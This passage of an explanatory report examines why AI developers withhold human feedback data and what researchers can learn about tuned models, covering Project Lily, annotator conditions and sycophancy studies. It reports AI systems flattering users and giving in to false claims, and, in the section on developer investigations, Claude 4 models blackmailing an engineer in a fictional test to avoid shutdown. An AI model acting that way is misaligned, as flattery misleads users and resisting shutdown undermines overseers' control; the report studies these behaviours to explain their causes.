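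Developers can still negotiate a default term. Lambert notes that NVIDIA used human preference data from Scale AI in its HelpSteer work, and NVIDIA still published HelpSteer datasets. NVIDIA had an unusual incentive to publish because it sells chips that other companies use to train models, and it benefits when more companies train them. A company that sells access to a chatbot would have less reason to pay for the right to publish.

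The largest developers have the most power to negotiate because data vendors give them priority. OpenAI or Google could probably get a clause allowing it to publish the data if it wanted one, whereas a small open project might have to accept the standard terms. Contracts therefore explain the shortage of human data in open projects better than they explain secrecy at the leading companies.

A ban on releasing the comparisons might not cover a description of them. The buyer and vendor agree on the instructions, so either might claim a say in publishing them, but the buyer could ask for permission to publish before signing the contract. The number of comparisons and the share that came from people should be even easier to disclose. Outsiders don't know whether current contracts forbid disclosing even these figures, because the contracts are also private.

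### User conversations and Project Lily

Some feedback data contains people's private conversations. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The investigation was based on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts.

A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes adds a "user memories summary", which describes the person's past uses of ChatGPT and may include where they live. The reviewer then summarizes the request in one sentence and compares a set of answers. According to Clubic, there are four answers, and the reviewer must note at least three ways they meet or miss OpenAI's aims. The reviewer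 scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

Four scored answers can produce up to six preference pairs, although OpenAI has not said how it uses the scores. The instructions tell reviewers to discourage flattery and claims of human experience. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the model may write "I found some information" but may not claim to be a chef with favourite dishes. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. A researcher who knew this would not treat a high score from a Project Lily reviewer as evidence that an answer was true.

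OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. Cox reports that OpenAI's guide also instructs contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information, so the company evidently expects some to get through. Several prompts that 404 Media saw included requests to keep the conversation secret.

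When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users about human review, the company did not answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance", according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but on a page that many users have probably never opened.

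The setting that allows OpenAI to train on conversations is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for Enterprise, Business and Edu accounts. Switching it off doesn't affect conversations that OpenAI has already collected. Tom's Hardware warns that deleting a conversation may not keep it out of training either, if an anonymized copy is already in a dataset.

Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations to improve its models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that the company removes account identifiers first and only includes users who have opted in. Clubic reports that the practice covers everyone who hasn't opted out. The difference matters because far more people keep a default setting than change it.

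Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the conversations, but a Project Lily record also has other parts. The last column of the table below is inferred from what each part contains.

| Part of the record | Content | Could OpenAI publish it without exposing users? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction guide | How a good answer should read | Yes |
| Conversation | The user's real messages, after filtering | Only with consent, or after careful checks by people |
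| User memories summary | Past uses of ChatGPT, sometimes a location | No, because it could help identify the person |
| Reviewer's summary | One sentence on what the user wants | Usually, after a check |
| Critique | At least three points about the answers | Often, unless it repeats details from the conversation |
| Scores | A number from 1 to 7 for each answer | Yes, but single scores mean little without the text |

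Even a redacted sample can expose personal details. If a filter missed a detail in one conversation in a thousand, a release of 100,000 conversations would expose details from about 100 of them. When a contractor finds such a detail in private data, they can report it and OpenAI can remove the record, but nobody can recall a file that the public has already downloaded.

European law adds another obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, how the data will be used. As Constantin explains, this duty holds whether or not the recipient of the data could identify anyone. A company that never told users it might publish their conversations would therefore have trouble publishing them later, even with the names removed.

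A company could avoid most of these problems by asking for consent at the start, as the PRISM researchers did with their participants. Privacy also can't explain every closed dataset. Meta paid annotators to write the prompts for its Llama 2 comparisons, so the data doesn't contain customers' conversations, but Meta still kept the data private.

### Working conditions and ownership

A full account of a feedback dataset would describe the people who produced it and how the company treated them. Critics suspect that companies would rather avoid attention to these workers, though no leading developer has given this as a reason for keeping the data private.

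Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, conducted the research, and both campaign for better conditions. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of workers said they were paid for that time.

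People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and the respondents did many kinds of data work besides comparing chatbot answers. Pay also varies widely. A Project Lily reviewer in North America told 404 Media that the job paid more than $50 an hour, over three times the survey's median.

In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given estimated completion times thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. If workers who produce preference data face similar conditions, some of their recorded choices will reflect haste or confusion. The Project Lily reviewer, though better paid, also complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted each other.

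Outsiders can't easily learn about these problems from the workers, because restrictive non-disclosure agreements make it risky for workers to describe their jobs. The union and TechEquity object to these agreements. Even recruits may know little about the work before they start. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a Guardian investigation in which a technical writer from Texas took a job as a "writing analyst" expecting to write, but had to rate and moderate what Google's AI had written.

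Companies could disclose pay ranges, locations and time limits without identifying any worker or user. This would probably be harder for a company that buys data from vendors and doesn't know what the vendors' workers earn.

A different legal risk is that contractors' submissions can include text that belongs to a former employer or client. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes a class action whose plaintiffs accuse Mercor of training its clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes the claims, and the court has not yet ruled on them. *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* relays a Wired report that OpenAI asked contractors for actual documents, spreadsheets and code from earlier jobs. OpenAI reportedly told them to remove confidential and personal information first.

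If a developer published files containing other people's work, the owners could search for it and sue. This risk is a sound reason to withhold example documents, but it applies less to ordinary preference data, because the company's own model writes the answers and the worker only chooses between them. It doesn't apply to statistics or to instructions the developer wrote itself.

### Harmful requests and the public-good argument

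Safety feedback data contains harmful text by design. To teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer may collect such requests with answers that comply and answers that decline. If the model is capable enough, a "rejected" answer could contain accurate instructions for causing serious harm, and publishing the data would make those instructions available to everyone.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers rejected misuse as a reason to keep feedback data private. In a passage entitled "Alignment Data as a Public Good", Bai and colleagues said they would release their comparisons and regretted that other researchers often did not release theirs. They accepted that people could misuse language models but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". They thought sharing data was the easiest way for researchers to check each other's results, and that if companies kept their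 knowledge about safety to themselves, it would be almost impossible to build the expert community that the problem required.

A page later, Bai and colleagues raised a counterargument, warning that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. With preference data, this means swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. They cited an accident in which a bug reversed the reward while researchers were tuning GPT-2 on human preferences. The model still wrote fluently, but it had learned to produce negative text.

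Misuse is a real concern, but how serious it is depends on the data. Anthropic published both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the harmful answers in them came from models that were weak by current standards. A new dataset with detailed answers about weapons or hacking would be more dangerous. Helpfulness comparisons carry much less risk, so a developer could publish those and hold back the rest.

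Harmful requests can also be useful to outsiders without the answers. Bai and colleagues tried to detect such requests by measuring how far a model's internal representation of each one was from those of ordinary requests. Their best detector scored about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.94 after they gave it ten harmful requests as examples. A small sample of requests could therefore help other groups build filters without revealing dangerous instructions, though it might give some attackers ideas.

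Bai and colleagues also anticipated that companies might build alignment datasets from users' conversations and then cite privacy as a reason not to share them. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and publishing the alignment data. They had done this with their own dataset, so it contained no customers' messages.

Project Lily shows why that separation is difficult to maintain. Its reviewers use the same scores to discourage flattery, arguably a safety problem, and to reduce emojis, a matter of product style. OpenAI could not publish the safety judgements alone, because each score combines the two. Real conversations also cover situations that paid workers might never think to invent, so a company relying only on separate data would lose some realism. Anthropic has not kept to its 2022 position. It has published no preference data for later Claude models, and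 it now uses some customers' conversations.

Bai and colleagues also suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise create a public dataset of human preferences, with a wider range of people deciding what it should reward. At the prices Lambert quotes, annotating a collection the size of HH-RLHF would cost roughly $160,000 to $1.6 million, which a research funder could afford. The organisation would need to repeat much of the work as models improved. Because it would own the data and could obtain consent from everyone involved, it would avoid the contract and privacy problems that companies face. Its dataset still wouldn't contain the judgements that shaped ChatGPT or Claude.

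## What can researchers not find out without the data?

Without a developer's feedback data, outside researchers can measure what a tuned model does but usually can't establish which part of its training caused it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India when the user doubted it.

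### Five possible causes of one wrong answer

GPT-4 might have learned to back down from pretraining text, which contains many arguments in which someone gives way. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might have shown an assistant thanking users for corrections. People who compared answers might have preferred the agreeable ones. Or they might have preferred accurate answers, while the reward model wrongly learned to give apologies high scores. Finally, the company might have told the model to be accommodating in a system prompt, which contains instructions it adds to every conversation and users normally don't see.

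The conversation about rice would look the same in all five cases. To tell the causes apart, a researcher needs other records or answers to the same questions from other versions of the model.

| Possible causes | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| System prompt, or anything in training | The same model's answers without the system prompt |
| Pretraining text or example answers | Answers from the base model and from the version saved after SFT |
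| Pretraining text or human preferences | The base model's answers, and people's choices between agreeing and correcting answers |
| Pretraining text or reward model errors | The base model's answers, and the reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting answers |
| Example answers or human preferences | Versions saved before and after preference training, and people's choices |
| Example answers or reward model errors | Versions saved before and after preference training, and the reward model's scores |
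| Human preferences or reward model errors | People's choices and the reward model's scores for the same pairs |

Someone who can only chat with a commercial model can't make any of these comparisons. If a company publishes only the parameters of its final model, outsiders can make just the comparison without the system prompt.

### Querying assistants and analysing comparisons

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in the case of Llama 2. The assistants often repeated a user's false claim about who wrote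 a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

Developers had used human feedback to tune all five assistants, so feedback was a plausible cause. But the assistants had also all learned from large collections of text, and researchers could not tell from the queries which kind of training was responsible.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if there was no difference. They then estimated a weight α for each feature:

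P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the gap between two scores. If the answers differ in only one feature and its weight is 0.24, the probability rises from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect of any single feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

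Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. The analysis showed that the people who chose between answers in this dataset tended to favour agreement when the answers were otherwise alike, which researchers could not have learned by querying a finished assistant. It did not show how much of any assistant's sycophancy came from that tendency. Anthropic had used some of these comparisons to train Claude 2's reward model, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's data for GPT-4 had a similar bias.

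Anthropic's researchers also had the reward model, so they could compare its errors with people's. They wrote or generated responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. At least some of the reward model's errors therefore resemble human ones, and collecting more comparisons from similar workers might not remove them.

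Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. Some forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

### A 2026 check on whether users were right

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. With this in mind, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, re-examined three human preference datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has comparisons by people in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it.

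The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A negative number means that people preferred the less agreeable answer more often.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
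| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was right than when a moral claim was wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters did the reverse. A model tuned on Arena votes might therefore learn to excuse a user's bad behaviour, while one tuned on Community Alignment might learn to object to it. The three public datasets differ even in the direction of the effect, so outsiders have little basis for guessing what raters preferred in a private one.

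The grader agreed with the researchers' majority label on 92% of 299 test items, so it is reasonably reliable, but its errors could affect the smallest differences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their collectors asked different people in different ways. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose answers as if they were the user, Arena's voters were real users ranking models, and Community Alignment's collectors set out to record diverse values.

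### Training on the comparisons

Analysing people's choices shows what a dataset rewards, but a researcher has to train a model on the data to see what the model learns. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small open models, of up to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers. They then trained one copy of the fine-tuned model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with DPO. They tested the models at every stage, and the table averages the results over the models.

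| Test | Change from before tuning | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 983 immoral actions | Missed cases fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Rejecting 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement with the statements rose by 150% | SFT |
| Answering 817 questions truthfully | Accuracy fell by 25% | SFT |
| Keeping personal information private | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |
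| Avoiding toxic language | Negligible | No clear pattern |

Li and colleagues describe the result on immoral actions as a 31% improvement in machine ethics. That figure is the relative fall in the share of cases missed, which dropped by about 17.5 percentage points.

The models may also have improved on the ethics test partly because they learned to say yes more often. The test asks whether an action is against human morality, and the correct answer is always yes. The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a biased statement, and a yes counts against it. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test, which is what happened. Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the rise in stereotyping.

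Because they had the training data, Li and colleagues could also try to trace each change to particular records. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test example would change if a given training record had slightly more weight. For SFT they measured the error in predicting the chosen answer, and for PPO and DPO the error in predicting the choice between two answers. They picked out records that looked harmful to a human reader, and the estimates mostly matched that judgment. This is weak confirmation, because they did not remove the suspect records and train again to see whether the models improved.

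Human judges could still be a cause even though SFT had a large effect, because the SFT examples were answers people had chosen. The models were therefore already learning from human preferences before PPO or DPO began.

### Tracing sycophancy through open models

A few developers release the versions of a model saved after each training stage, together with the tuning data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three such models (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3) to find out when sycophancy appears. The three tests run on each model covered challenges to correct answers, agreement with opinions, and flattering personal advice.

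In all nine cases, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. SmolLM3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 71.4% of the time as a base model and 91.8% after SFT, and preference training left that figure unchanged.

The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning occurred in Olmo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%. The rise came during the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training had ended. A researcher with only the base and final versions could easily have attributed the rise to the preference data.

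Sycophancy may start even earlier. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes previous work in which a suggested answer began to sway OLMo 2 within a few billion tokens of pretraining. The paper itself follows 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training played a much bigger role. They challenged the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' most similar test, which used mathematical and medical questions, the figures for an Olmo 3 model of the same size were 60.5% and 63.8%. The questions and the wording of the challenges differed, so both results can be right. Both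 teams found that sycophancy fell after DPO in Tülu 3.

Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause in Olmo 3's preference data. In nearly half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the tuned model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

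DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and here that apparently included a tendency to give in. Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. They predicted each tuned model's sycophancy from

ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen model / sycophancy rate of the rejected model)

The value is 0 when the two models are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for the Qwen pair. It accounted for 76% of the variation among the tuned models.

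No single record showed the problem. Only 4% of the records were conversations with more than one turn, and the user made a factual correction in only 11 conversations. None of those 11 showed a model accepting a false claim. Removing up to 60,000 records that an attribution method had flagged made little difference. Finding the cause required knowing which model wrote each answer. Tülu 3's developers published their preference pairs without this information, so Blank and colleagues could not make the same calculation for that dataset.

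These results concern preferences that developers assigned or an AI judged, so the balance may differ in a model tuned mainly on human choices. They still show that publishing prompts, answers and labels may not be enough to explain a behaviour.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Commercial developers don't normally release intermediate versions of their chatbots, so the public depends on the company to explain changes in a chatbot's behavior. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Anyone using ChatGPT could observe this behavior. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring an older version of the model the next day. An outsider who tested ChatGPT during that changeover would not have known whether a difference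 came from the new prompt or the older model.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he had found this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one published on 2 May. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

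Outsiders could not have discovered OpenAI's explanation by talking to the model. They can't verify it either, because OpenAI didn't publish the clicks or the weight it gave them, and it reported no test of the same update without the new signal. OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment" and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

The two posts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. In the shorter one, OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models, while in the longer one it describes an additional signal that the update introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

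A chatbot's memory of a user may contribute to inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, such agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A researcher who tests a chatbot from a new account would miss this effect.

OpenAI had access to the data but still did not catch the problem in time. The update did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

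### What developers traced in 2026

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a more thorough investigation by OpenAI, whose models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared answers to the same tasks, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for this personality tended to favour answers with the creature words.

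The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which never had that setting. Users could notice the goblins, but they couldn't see the reward scores, training examples or usage figures for each personality. OpenAI doesn't state in the post whether human judgements shaped the reward, so the reward signal it traced the habit to may not have come from human feedback.

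In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that a gap in Anthropic's feedback data helped explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether it had spread from training for other skills, or whether safety training had not covered the situation.

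The researchers concluded that Claude resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training didn't cover situations like the test. Most of the data that taught Claude to be helpful and harmless was ordinary chats, but in the test Claude acted on its own with software tools. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. To test this, they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding tools to the safety training also helped, even though the tools weren't useful for the tasks.

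New stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so a successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that it was encouraged by accidental rewards. An outsider could have observed the blackmail, but not that the training data lacked tools or that misbehaviour declined during training.

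### Annotators and their instructions

Outsiders who worked out what a private dataset rewards would still not know whose preferences it reflected. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that who these workers are and how their workplaces affect their choices remain open questions. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, he also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. People may be more inclined to reward agreement with their own opinions than with a stranger's. The workers who produced HH-RLHF judged answers in their own conversations, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up, but for most private datasets outsiders do not know whether the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers.

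Outsiders also can't tell how often annotators disagreed. If three out of five people prefer an answer that agrees with the user, the majority label is the same as if all five had. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference implies a gap of only 0.4 between the two answers' scores, while a 95% preference implies a gap of almost 3. A sycophantic model might reflect a broad consensus or a slim majority. A developer that collected only one judgement per pair can't measure disagreement on individual pairs either.

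The annotators' instructions show what the developer was trying to achieve. If the developer told annotators to prefer answers that correct a mistaken user, a model that gives in to a user who is wrong about rice production has failed to learn this, perhaps because of the annotators or the reward model. If the developer told them to reward deference, the model is doing what its developer asked. Lambert says that closed development prevents outsiders from checking whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions.

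OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Outsiders could therefore see that the April 2025 update departed from OpenAI's stated aims, but not whether the instructions to annotators reflected those aims. Users who clicked thumbs-up were following their own standards.

When an AI model judges the answers, its grading rubric takes the place of these instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They tuned a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised these values and matching rubrics that played them down. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, whereas randomly chosen values had mixed effects. The increase is modest and comes from a single model and values selected to produce it,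 but it shows that a rubric that emphasises kindness can make a model less likely to correct its users. Outsiders rarely see companies' rubrics.

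## What can be learned by querying a tuned model?

Researchers who don't have a developer's feedback data can still question the tuned model to learn how it behaves. If they can put the same questions to the model as it was before tuning, they can also show that tuning changed its behaviour. How much they learn depends first on what the developer lets outsiders see.

### Levels of access

In the most basic form of black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the replies. A chat model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a single answer is one of many possible ones. To find out how often the model gives a certain answer, the researcher has to send the same prompt repeatedly. If an answer has a probability of 1%, the researcher needs about 300 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

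Some developers also return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the researcher can get the probabilities of "A", "B" and the other options from a single query.

| Access | What it permits | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Estimating how often the model gives an answer, by asking many times | Very rare answers, or how the model behaved before tuning |
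| Text with log-probabilities | Reading the probabilities of short answers from one query | How the model behaved before tuning |
| A matching base model as well | Measuring the total change from post-training | Which stage of post-training caused the change |
| Full weights | Keeping the model unchanged, running it without a system prompt, examining its internal workings, training it further | What the feedback data contained |

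*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) sorts models by what their developers have released. Open models, such as OLMo, have public weights and documented training data. Semi-closed models, such as Llama, have public weights but secret training data. Closed models, such as ChatGPT, have secret weights and training data and run behind an API, an interface through which other software can send them prompts. Researchers can run any of the tests below on a semi-closed model if its developer has also released the base version, but they can't check their explanations of the results against the training data.

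### Fixed question sets

Many studies put a fixed list of questions to a model and compare its answers with people's. The researcher chooses the questions before seeing any answers and starts a new conversation for each one, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a separate API call, with no conversation history, for each of the 62 statements in a political questionnaire. The researcher also repeats each question, shuffles the answer options between repetitions, and records the exact model version and settings.

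The best-known study of this kind is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew had published each respondent's answers and background, so the researchers could compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

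For each question, they read the log-probabilities of the answer letters, converted them to probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then measured how far they would have to move the model's probabilities along the scale of answers to match the group's. With N answers in order, the score for one question is

1 − (average number of steps moved) / (N − 1)

Suppose 40% of a group choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that always answers A is off by one step for 30% of the group, two steps for 20% and three steps for 10%, an average of 1.0 step. Its score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that picks letters at random, with 25% on each, is off by 0.5 steps on average and scores 0.83, which is higher even though the first model always gives the group's most popular answer.

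Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the American public better than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. When Santurkar and colleagues asked the models to answer as a member of a particular group, the match usually improved, but only modestly, and the models still matched some groups better than others.

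### Base and tuned versions compared

A low score alone doesn't show the effect of tuning, because the model may have scored just as low before. To measure that effect, a researcher asks the base and tuned versions identical questions in the same format and subtracts one result from the other. Santurkar and colleagues had access to both kinds of model. The table shows scores for two of OpenAI's models, where a higher score means a closer match.

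| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, although in these figures the tuned model matches every group less well than the base model does. Its score fell less for liberals (0.05) than for very conservative people (0.11). The scores probably fell for every group because the tuned model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer, while people in any group disagree with each other. For instance, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is more uniform than Democrats' views. On religion, it was closest to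 conservatives.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI didn't build text-davinci-003 from davinci. OpenAI's documentation at the time traced it to a later base model, code-davinci-002, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so human feedback doesn't seem to push every model in the same political direction.

The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the contractors who had worked on InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. This might mean that the contractors passed on their opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude this because OpenAI had not published the data or the identities of the workers behind its commercial models.

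A political slant can also predate tuning. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a test on survey questions that a strongly conservative group and a liberal group answer differently. Before any tuning, the base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions set aside for testing.

### The answer-order objection

Models often favour a multiple-choice answer because of its letter or position. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models were biased towards or against the letter "A", and tuned models were about as biased as base models. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could change which sex seemed to be the majority in the population GPT-2 represented.

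To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options, or a large sample of orders. The base models' answers then became almost evenly spread, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but most were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

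Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then returned to the Pew questions. A model that guesses will best match whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, as the 0.83 score above illustrates. The groups that base models had seemed to represent best, such as moderates and people on low incomes, were those with the most evenly spread answers. They suggested that the models' answer biases could also explain the apparent shift towards liberals after tuning.

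The objection is strongest for base models and for rankings of groups. It is less conclusive for text-davinci-003, because Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options reordered and reported that their results held. Researchers can't settle the disagreement with new queries because OpenAI switched off the original study's OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003, in January 2024.

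### Forced choices and changes of wording

Multiple-choice surveys also force models to take positions that they might not take in conversation. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tuned models on the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time.

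The researchers read 100 of the answers that made no valid choice. In 95, the model said it couldn't hold or express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. Santurkar and colleagues had found refusal rates as low as 1–2%, but their method looked only at the probabilities of the listed options. Log-probabilities are precise, but researchers can use them to calculate a probability for "agree" even when the model would almost never write that answer.

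Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. Röttger and colleagues prepared ten versions of the question that introduced each statement, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Changing the wording moved each model's overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with every version, so the direction of the result was much more reliable than its size.

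Later studies have found the same kind of sensitivity and developed ways to reduce it:

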